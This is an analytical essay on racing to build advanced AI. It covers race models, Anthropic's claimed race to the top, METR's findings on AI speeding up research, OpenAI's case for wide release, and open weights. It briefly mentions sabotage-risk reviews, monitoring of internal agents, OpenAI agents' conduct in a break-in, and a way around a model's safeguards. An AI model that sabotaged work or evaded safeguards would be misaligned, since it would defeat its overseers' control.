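Rendall and colleagues also respond to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the United States should build up a lead and then use part of it to work on safety. They say this assumes that China would do nothing while it fell behind, and that Washington would choose to use the lead for safety when the time came. They would prefer to share alignment research, even without getting anything in return, because no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

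A defender of racing can accept the table but dispute the values in it. Cooperation is worth 5 only if each side can check that the other is keeping its word and punish it if not, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement. Until such an agreement exists, the row in which racing is the cautious choice still applies. Anthropic adds that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. And a country that wrongly assumes its rival is racing can slow down later, but it may discover the opposite mistake too late.

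This argument seems to me the best reply available, but it mostly supports having a lead over worse actors. Anthropic's plan for getting that lead relies on chip controls, better security and the export of American technology.

None of these requires an American company to train models as fast as it can. By September 2026 Amodei himself thought that developers could coordinate on a slower pace without giving up the American lead. Chip controls do carry a risk, however. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American restrictions corner China and push it to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan.

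### How a lab can doubt the race and still run

China's intentions are uncertain, but American companies are clearly racing each other. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He adds that he does not mean that greatly accelerating the research is the right collective action, especially in the short term. OpenAI published the essay alongside figures on its own acceleration. Fortune reported that experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August.

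The two statements are consistent because one is about what OpenAI should do given what its rivals are doing, and the other is about what all of them should do together. In a simple example with five laboratories, all five lose a point for each one that speeds up, because everyone has less time to make AI safe. A laboratory that stays slow while any other speeds up loses three more points because it falls behind.

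If the other four speed up, the fifth loses seven points by staying slow and five by speeding up, so it speeds up. The chief scientist of any of the five could truthfully write what Pachocki wrote, even though all five then lose five points each and would have lost nothing if they had all stayed slow.

In this example no laboratory wants to speed up alone, because it would lose a point and gain nothing. If all five promised to stay slow and believed each other, that would be enough to keep them slow. But suppose that pulling ahead is worth two points in revenue or influence. Each laboratory would then be tempted to break its promise, and the agreement would need enforcement. The first case describes the real industry if the companies mainly fear falling behind, and the second does if they also want to win.

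Pachocki wants mandatory safety standards for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies, and he says that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if it has to. He also lists preventing an "extreme concentration of power" among the tasks of the next few years, because a few people with the kind of large computer that OpenAI and a few other companies are building will be able to do what once took thousands of experts.

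His account explains why a company with doubts might keep going, but it doesn't show that the company does any good by staying at the frontier. He argues for that separately, saying that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI. He considers this the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, but warns that it must not become an excuse for recklessness. Competition also doesn't determine all of OpenAI's choices. Pachocki says that the company could make its models better at mathematical research but gives priority to self-improvement and automated alignment research.

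### Everyone can say it

Google could have argued in 2015 that an established company was safer than a start-up that still had to prove itself. OpenAI could say the same about Anthropic, and Anthropic about xAI. They can't all be the best choice. A founder's confidence in being the better actor is weak evidence, because founders of worse companies would feel it too, though some versions of the argument could still be true.

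The most optimistic groups are also the most likely to act on this argument. Suppose ten groups are each considering whether to start a laboratory, and another laboratory would do harm. If each group has an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and Rendall and colleagues apply it to AI development, where the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries.

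The symmetry is less complete between countries, since democracies have checks on power that China lacks. But Chinese officials who read that Americans hope for a lead large enough to dictate terms would want to avoid losing, even if they did not think their own system was better. A freelance policy adviser argued in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026) that it is unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it at the negotiating table.

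A few days before an international AI conference opened in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one of the meetings there said the plan had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

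## The argument that a careful leader can afford safety and raise standards

Anthropic says that a careful developer near the front can do more than keep a worse one out of first place. It makes two further claims, which need different evidence. The first is that a developer well ahead of its rivals can spend months on testing and safety research without losing its place. The second is that a leader's good example gets its rivals to raise their standards, which Amodei calls the race to the top.

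A company could have time for safety without raising its rivals' standards, or the reverse. A leader might work carefully but in secret, leaving its rivals nothing to copy. A company in third place might have no time to spare and still publish safety methods that everyone adopts.

Amodei admits a tension that affects both claims: a leading company has more influence over its rivals, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If being ahead does speed up the field, a lead has to allow more caution than everyone lost when the company sped up to get ahead.

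### How much caution a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a very simple race. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of caution *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds powerful AI first. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

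A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Take two developers who know each other's capability, and let *D* be the gap between them. If the leader chooses caution *s*, the follower can either accept defeat or undercut. If it accepts defeat, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. To win instead, the follower has to make up the gap by cutting its own caution to just below *s* − *D*. It then succeeds with about that probability, so undercutting is worth *s* − *D*. The follower holds back as long as

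*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*

The leader will win and wants to survive, so it is as cautious as it can be without provoking the follower. Armstrong and colleagues give this level of caution as *D*/*e*, capped at 1.

Suppose that *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5. The most caution the leader can sustain is then 0.4. At that level the follower gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by accepting defeat and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by undercutting, so it gains nothing by undercutting. If the leader tried 0.5, the follower would get 0.25 by accepting defeat and 0.3 by undercutting. It would undercut, the leader would reduce its caution in response, and this would continue until caution fell to 0.4.

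If *e* = 1, the same lead allows a caution level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 would double the leader's caution in either case. In this model, a larger lead allows more caution, but how much more depends on how much the developers dread each other's success.

### Fear of a rival as enmity

Someone who expects a rival to use powerful AI to rule everyone else will put *e* close to 1. Fear of concentrated power therefore makes this race more dangerous, even if the fear is justified. Rendall and colleagues describe the same reasoning among governments, whose officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

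Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same enmity, but their derivation doesn't use the leader's. If the teams' levels of enmity differ, the leader's caution depends on how much the follower fears the leader. A company that wants room to be careful therefore has a practical reason to convince its rivals that its victory would be tolerable. Talk of a lead large enough to dictate terms makes them harder to convince.

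Fear of disaster has the opposite effect. Suppose a follower values its own success at 100, its rival's at 50 and a disaster at 0, so that *e* is 0.5. If it comes to see a disaster as far worse, at −900, then on a scale from disaster to its own success, the rival's success moves from halfway up to 95% of the way up, and *e* falls to 0.05. A lead of 0.2 is then enough for complete caution. The follower dislikes its rival as much as before, but who wins now matters much less to it than whether there is a disaster.

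This can help people who worry about both dangers consider the effects of their own statements. Warnings about what a rival would do with power encourage racing, while warnings that AI could escape everyone's control discourage it if the follower believes them.

### More teams and more information

The developers in this model don't choose the gap between them. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill counts for a lot and a team gains little by skimping on safety. They then compare races in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

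| Teams | Enmity | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams increase the danger throughout the table. When everyone's capability is public, this happens because adding teams shrinks the average gap between the top two, which is μ/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams, or μ/3 with two teams and μ/6 with five. This is a problem for founders who join the race to make it safer, since another strong team tends to narrow the leader's advantage. There is an exception when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

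Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. A merger would make an accident less likely by leaving the technology in fewer hands, so someone who fears concentrated power can't simply adopt their advice.

Even the developers lose from this race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), named after a promise by AI developers to share out any extreme profits, builds on the same model and gives a formula for what each team can expect before anyone knows who will lead. For two teams it is *S*(1 − *e*/2), where *S* is the average chance of avoiding disaster. When *e* = 1, each team regards the other's victory as no better than a catastrophe. If capabilities are also public, *S* is one third and each team expects one sixth. If both teams could commit to complete caution, each would expect one half, three times as much.

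Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that it was always safest for teams to know no one's capability, not even their own. Whether it is safer for them to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the parameter values. In the table, knowing everyone's is safer when enmity (*e*) is 0.5. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, it is more dangerous, with a risk of 42% compared with 33% when teams know only their own.

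*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) reconsiders the question for states developing a dangerous military technology. In its model, information can lead states to compete less if they discover that they are far apart, or to cut safety drastically if they discover that they are close. On balance, public information was less risky than private information. The model also allows the better-performing state to lose sometimes, whereas in the older model the smallest advantage decides the race. Races were usually more dangerous when better performance was more likely to win.

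### When a leader can pause

The older model leaves out much else, some of which Armstrong and colleagues point out. In the model, each team decides once, so nobody can pause and start again. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and complete caution eliminates the risk. The teams also get their leads by luck, whereas a real company usually has to earn its lead by moving fast, and its rivals respond.

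Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a toy model from Joe Carlsmith to explain what developers can lose by racing for a lead. In the model, AI stays safe as long as developers don't go beyond the most capable system they know how to handle. Safety research raises that limit, and restraint keeps developers within it. Racing weakens restraint and leaves less time for research. A company that raced to get its lead may therefore have extra time but know less about how to use it.

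In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate, more slowly than AI does when the firms develop it at full speed, and disaster becomes possible once the best model gets ahead of safety. In the paper's "pacing profile", the firm behind always develops AI at full speed. The firm ahead advances to a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up.

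A lead gives a developer time for safety work, but no more than the follower needs to close the gap. A gap that would take the follower six months to close at its current speed lasts only three if it doubles that speed. If the leader's success has made the whole field faster, the same lead allows a shorter pause.

Firms in this model slow down only when the danger is large enough to threaten their profits. Starting level with each other and with safety, both do at least as well by keeping pace with safety as by racing for ever if

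λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

Here λ is the annual hazard of disaster when models are ahead of safety, and *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the top speed of development. The difference α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when both develop at full speed. If safety progresses at half the top speed and profits would grow by 20% a year, pacing is worthwhile once the hazard reaches 10% a year.

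In a middle range above that level, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. At still higher levels of hazard, racing by both firms is no longer stable. All this assumes that the firms agree on the size of the hazard, but people who run AI companies disagree widely about it.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can develop a model internally before its rival can see it, the firm can build a bigger lead before the rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. This differs from the older finding that ignorance is safest, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm can respond to what it learns by slowing down.

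*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is less encouraging about restraint by one company. It models three equal laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe as they race from AI that can automate programming work in machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing takes them 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. If a common rule fixed how much computing power each could spend on research, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1%.

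When only one laboratory follows the slower plan, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less than the full benefit. More safety research is no substitute for slowing down either. If every laboratory raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power but kept racing, the risk would still be 53.6%.

Gan traces most of this to the prize for coming first. A racing laboratory accepts another month's delay only if the delay removes at least 8.3 points of accumulated hazard. Without that prize, 0.75 points would be enough. If all the laboratories published their findings at once, so that none could get ahead, they would slow to the coordinated pace.

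The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario, not measurements, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the laboratories choose to race at that speed. The comparison between one laboratory's restraint and a common rule is therefore more useful than the exact percentages. The model also treats the laboratories as identical, so it can't show how much more freedom a strong leader would have to slow down.

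*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a little evidence from an experiment with people, in which players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. The race was short, the players risked only their own prospects, and the analysis was exploratory, not preregistered. But the finding suggests that a follower could neglect safety even when the leader is careful. In reality, a follower can do serious harm without winning, a possibility that the model of Armstrong and colleagues rules out.

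### Which practices have spread

These models leave out the possibility that a leader changes its rivals' standards by example. Amodei says this happens when companies adopt each other's published safety methods, when the public learns from detailed risk analyses, and when good staff choose employers with good practices. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

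Amodei's claim is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of people. But he doesn't name the companies or the practices, so outsiders can't check it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters to recruits.

Published safety frameworks are an easier test. They describe which dangerous capabilities a company looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. No law required them to, so Anthropic's example may well have encouraged the other two, although the British government had asked leading companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

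A few days after DeepMind published, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to produce frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs that month, xAI's only as a draft. Their waiting until the deadline suggests that Anthropic's example was not enough to move them. Only the companies closest to Anthropic in outlook acted before governments set a date. California has since passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish such frameworks.

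Anthropic didn't go first in everything, and the order of two METR reviews doesn't suggest that OpenAI was following it. METR published an assessment of the risks from OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, and its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared that October. The two exercises did differ, since Anthropic had written its own case that its models were very unlikely to sabotage people's work in ways that led to catastrophe, and had shown METR the unredacted drafts.

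An outside organisation can also spread a practice by taking it from one company to the next. METR (2025) described its research as informing how companies manage risk and how governments track it. METR has investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face break-in and assessed how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It has also helped test how well OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. A practice can spread this way without a leading company setting an example or a government requiring it, though it helps if a company can tell its lawyers that a competitor has already agreed to the same practice.

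The clearest recent case in Anthropic's favour is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having them. At the end of that month, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps, and Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it alongside Anthropic. Anthropic may have supplied the idea, but the other companies adopted it in a document they signed with a government. The two events came too close together to separate their effects.

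The Accord also shows that only some standards have spread. Gan notes that it covers safety controls and audits but has no penalties and doesn't address the speed of development. Fudenberg and Koh record that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support soon after Amodei called for a slower pace. A company gives up almost nothing by voicing support while its rivals keep going, far less than it would by slowing down.

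*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) discusses why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Its most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of failures. An admired competitor might help bring about such rules, but its example would not replace them.

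The benefit of a race to the top also depends on how high the leader's standards are. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces grades that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, gave companies in mid-2025 for their planning against existential risks. Anthropic got the highest grade, a D. Google DeepMind got a D minus, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI and two Chinese companies failed. By then Anthropic had been setting an example with its safety framework for almost two years. The grades predate embedded evaluators and the Accord, so the industry might deserve higher grades today.

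Mowshowitz objects more broadly that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practice, and that this is a poor bargain if even the best practice is inadequate. He also points to Amodei's admission that the race to the top works from second place. If rivals copy a respected company in second place nearly as readily as they copy the leader, that company has little reason to speed up just to set an example.

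### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR's November 2026 assessment is the best outside evidence on how quickly Anthropic is speeding up. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of the access as unprecedented and credits Anthropic for allowing it.

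Anthropic keeps its own version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

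Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says the lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

METR is confident that the extra speed didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. He also cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may be a poor guide to messier work.

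If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, sets out the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on both the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, the methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.

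Better methods in turn require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't speed up, progress grows only with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast to make progress two to three times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. She calls the figure very uncertain, though staff at Anthropic informally report a gain of about twelve times.

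Readers can't check METR's conclusions for themselves because Anthropic had METR remove some of the evidence, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. A company would give this reason whether it was worried about the pace of the whole field or protecting a commercial advantage.

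Even a company with good intentions would help rivals go faster by publishing its methods, but hiding its progress makes it harder for them to trust a shared slowdown. Letting an outsider see everything and publish only the speed of that progress is a reasonable compromise, provided the public trusts the outsider. METR itself says the redactions leave the public relying on its judgement more than would be ideal.

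METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have given the most direct evidence on whether the company uses its lead to be more careful. Outsiders have an estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up, but no independent figure for the share of its effort that goes into safety.

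Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause. Anthropic said publicly in its August 2026 risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

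*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its case on the same subject, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

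These reviews are some of the best evidence that Anthropic's openness has value, because the company gave its critic the material to correct it. They also show that a company's own account of its speed can lag behind what it privately thinks possible.

On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, in which the company based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the assessment is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading.

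Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's original share prospectus, filed in October, to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reads it as claiming that the business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. A company that believes this does not think it has much of a lead to give up for safety.

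## The argument that early, wide release keeps power spread

Even a careful developer that wins the race ends up holding the most powerful AI. OpenAI proposes to address this by sharing the technology with as many people as possible. If this keeps power spread out, faster development can help, because each advance gives the public something new to use.

### OpenAI's case

In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman responded with a post on his personal blog. According to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*, he compared the struggle over AGI to the "ring of power", after the ring in Tolkien's novels that gives its owner dominion over others. He thought people who have seen AGI can't stop trying to control it. The only solution he could think of was to share the technology broadly, "and for no one to have the ring".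 The comparison is awkward for him, since Tolkien's heroes destroy the ring instead of sharing it. He proposed to share the technology by empowering individuals and making sure that the democratic system stays in control.

About two weeks later, Altman made similar commitments on OpenAI's behalf in *Our principles*. The company would put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible, and democratic processes, not just AI companies, would settle the key decisions. He also defended practices that he admitted "look weird", such as buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue to make AI cheap enough for everyone. He allowed for an exception to these commitments, saying he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to trade some empowerment for more resilience.

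In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Pachocki set out three goals for OpenAI: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy while working to share the gains, and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They argued that concentrated power makes societies fragile and that widely shared power makes them more adaptable and free. They also wanted an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary.

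The argument has three premises: access to AI gives people power, early release lets society adapt to each level of AI capability before the next one arrives, and abundant computing power makes access cheap.

The automated researcher fits this plan less well than the other two goals do. Almost anyone could use a personal assistant, but a system that designs better AI is mainly useful to an AI company. OpenAI will have it before anyone else and can use it to build the next model. Its advantage was still limited in September 2026. Fortune reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours needed a human to step in at least once. Altman and Pachocki hope that AI will do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, and say that alignment research can't advance fast enough without such help. They may be right, but this argument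 about safety doesn't show that the system would spread power.

### Releasing models in stages

OpenAI's approach to release, which it calls iterative deployment, dates from 2019, when the company held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. Altman now calls that worry misplaced, but says it led to iterative deployment, which he considers one of OpenAI's most important discoveries. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman wrote in February 2023, argues that releasing weaker systems first lets people learn from their mistakes while the stakes are low, instead of having to get everything right on the first attempt, and gives lawmakers time to write rules.

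Altman also thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve gradually, partly because this would leave less of a compute overhang, a stock of unused computing power that would allow a sudden jump in capability once methods improved enough to use it.

Suppose the cost of computing power halves every two years and everyone stops developing AI for ten years. The same money then buys 2⁵, or 32, times as much computing power. The first developer to start again could go straight to a model trained with that much more, and society would have had no experience with anything in between. If development had continued, people would have had experience with models from each of the five doublings along the way.

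The example assumes that chips keep getting cheaper during a pause in AI development. This was more plausible when video games and ordinary computing funded most progress in chips. Spending on AI now funds much of it, so a long pause would probably slow that progress too, which would shrink the overhang. The overhang would be smaller still if the pause also limited the building of data centres.

Before publishing, Altman sent a draft to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Soares doubted that releasing models continuously would smooth out the sharp changes he expected. He pointed out that researchers can also learn about a model without selling it, by studying how it works inside. He thought that if capabilities stopped advancing, alignment researchers would have many years of work to catch up on. He suspected that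 the case for deployment was partly a rationalisation for the enjoyable work of making models more capable.

Soares may be wrong about the sharp changes, but even smooth progress can be too fast for iterative deployment to help much. Altman writes that society and technology evolve together and that this "requires time". Suppose society needs six months to adapt to each new model by fixing software, retraining staff and updating laws. It keeps up if a new model appears every six months, but if one appears every three months, it falls three months further behind with each release and is two years behind after two years.

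These numbers are invented, but Anthropic did produce four versions of its Mythos model between April and November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the score on one of the company's hacking tests rose from 61.7% to 76.3% between the last two versions. A security team that had prepared for the earlier model would have had to prepare again.

### Buying the computing power

In February 2024, a year after Altman had warned about an overhang, news broke that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand chip production. Critics pointed out that so many new chips would make the overhang worse. He didn't get $7 trillion, but OpenAI has since bought computing power on a scale that would have seemed implausible in 2023. In August, Deutscher (2026) reported one lease in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. In November, OpenAI took a further 457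 megawatts for six years, as Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*.

One defence is that companies will use all of these chips to train models or answer customers, so the public will soon see what the chips can do.

But chips can be switched from one job to another. Suppose OpenAI gets its automated researcher to work, and each copy needs 100 chips. With 10,000 chips it could run 100 copies on the first day, and with a million it could run 10,000, even if all of the chips had been doing other work the night before. A larger stock of chips means a larger jump when the method arrives, so OpenAI's purchases do undercut the argument that Altman made in 2023. In the same post, he suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models.

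The purchases fit his 2026 argument better. Ten gigawatts divided equally among the world's population is a little over one watt per person. A top AI chip and its cooling draw more than a thousand watts, so more than a thousand people would have to share each chip. Giving everyone a personal AGI they can use for more than an occasional chat would require many more data centres.

However, building them would not ensure that everyone got a share. In the ring post, as quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, Altman predicted that demand for AI would be "essentially uncapped". If so, extra supply may not make AI cheap for people with little money, because richer customers will keep finding profitable uses for it. OpenAI will too, and it has to decide how much of its computing power to sell and how much to use for its own research.

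The purchases also concentrate control of the supply. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) attributes $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts to OpenAI and $671.5 billion to Anthropic. The buyers' shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 4,000, more than twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market. The index overstates the concentration, because contracts leave out the data centres that companies such as Google build for themselves, and AIStockWire counts some deals at their maximum value. Even so, the concentration fits poorly with a plan to spread power.

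### What a user's access is worth

Access to a good model gives people some power. A tenant can check whether an eviction notice is legal, and a local reporter can search ten years of council accounts in an afternoon. An opposition party can work out what a budget would cost without a ministry's staff. Rich people and governments have always been able to hire experts for such work. When everyone else can do it too, they can more easily challenge the people in charge.

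The power a person gains from access to a model depends on how much they can afford to use it. Anthropic charges vetted customers $40 for each million tokens, or pieces of words, that Mythos 5.2 writes. A customer with $100 to spend gets 2.5 million tokens, and one with $1 billion gets 25 trillion. Both have access to the same model, but only the second can afford enough of it to replace a large workforce. If everyone's computing power doubled, both would get more done, but the ratio between them would stay the same.

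Access can also end suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and it thought this a poor reason to recall a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

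Fable's users had to wait until 1 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported the government's reversal 18 days after the shutdown. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to its models. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) noted that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anyone worried about the power of private companies might welcome this government check on one of them. But users had no say, and the government ended the dispute with better access than users had.

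A provider can also make access worse without ending it. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes an Anthropic policy that let the company degrade some answers, without telling users, when they seemed to be using its model to train a competitor. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to make the decision.

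The table compares a customer's access with some stronger positions.

| What a person has | What it allows | How it can end or lose its value |
|---|---|---|
| An account with a provider | Using the model within the provider's rules | The provider or a government withdraws it |
| A few shares in the provider | A part of the profits, but seldom much influence | The company fails or issues many new shares |
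| A vote on how companies may build and use AI | A say in rules that bind the provider too | Those in power ignore or abolish the vote |
| A copy of the weights and chips to run it | Using and changing the model without permission | Newer models overtake it |

OpenAI's "personal AGI" would presumably be an account, which would not give its holder a vote on the company's decisions. OpenAI also promises democratic decisions, but neither *Our principles* nor *Built for broad benefit* describes a body through which the public could decide what OpenAI trains or releases. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* asks how democratic control is supposed to work while AI companies spend millions on political lobbying. It also points out that Altman considers only power held by a few companies or by the people, and leaves out a market with many competing providers.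 By making access the goal, OpenAI can present itself as spreading power while keeping its central position. OpenAI has praised competition elsewhere, so leaving out a competitive market may be an omission in one essay rather than a settled view.

Altman and Pachocki compare AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s. But customers could rely on electricity because of rules and ownership that the companies had not volunteered, so the comparison supports a different conclusion from theirs. States regulated what electricity companies could charge and obliged them to serve the public. Most farms got power only after the mid-1930s, when federal loans helped farmers set up cooperatives and own the supply themselves.

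### Publishing the weights

With open weights, users don't have to rely on a provider's goodwill. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued in July 2024 that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2023 that it would be a catastrophe if campaigns based on fear of AI succeeded in restricting open models, because a small number of companies would then control AI.

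By July 2025 Zuckerberg was more guarded. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. LeCun left around the end of that year to start his own company.

Altman had meanwhile moved a little toward openness. He admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models but kept its strongest ones closed.

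The main objection to open weights is misuse. The average user of a published model writes software or does homework, but the risk of a cyberattack or a new pathogen depends on the worst user. A provider that catches someone planning an attack can close the account, but nobody can do this to a person who runs the model at home. Soares made a similar point about access to early AGI in general, which he compared to putting "a nuclear bomb in every household", though he was happy for everyone to share the benefits.

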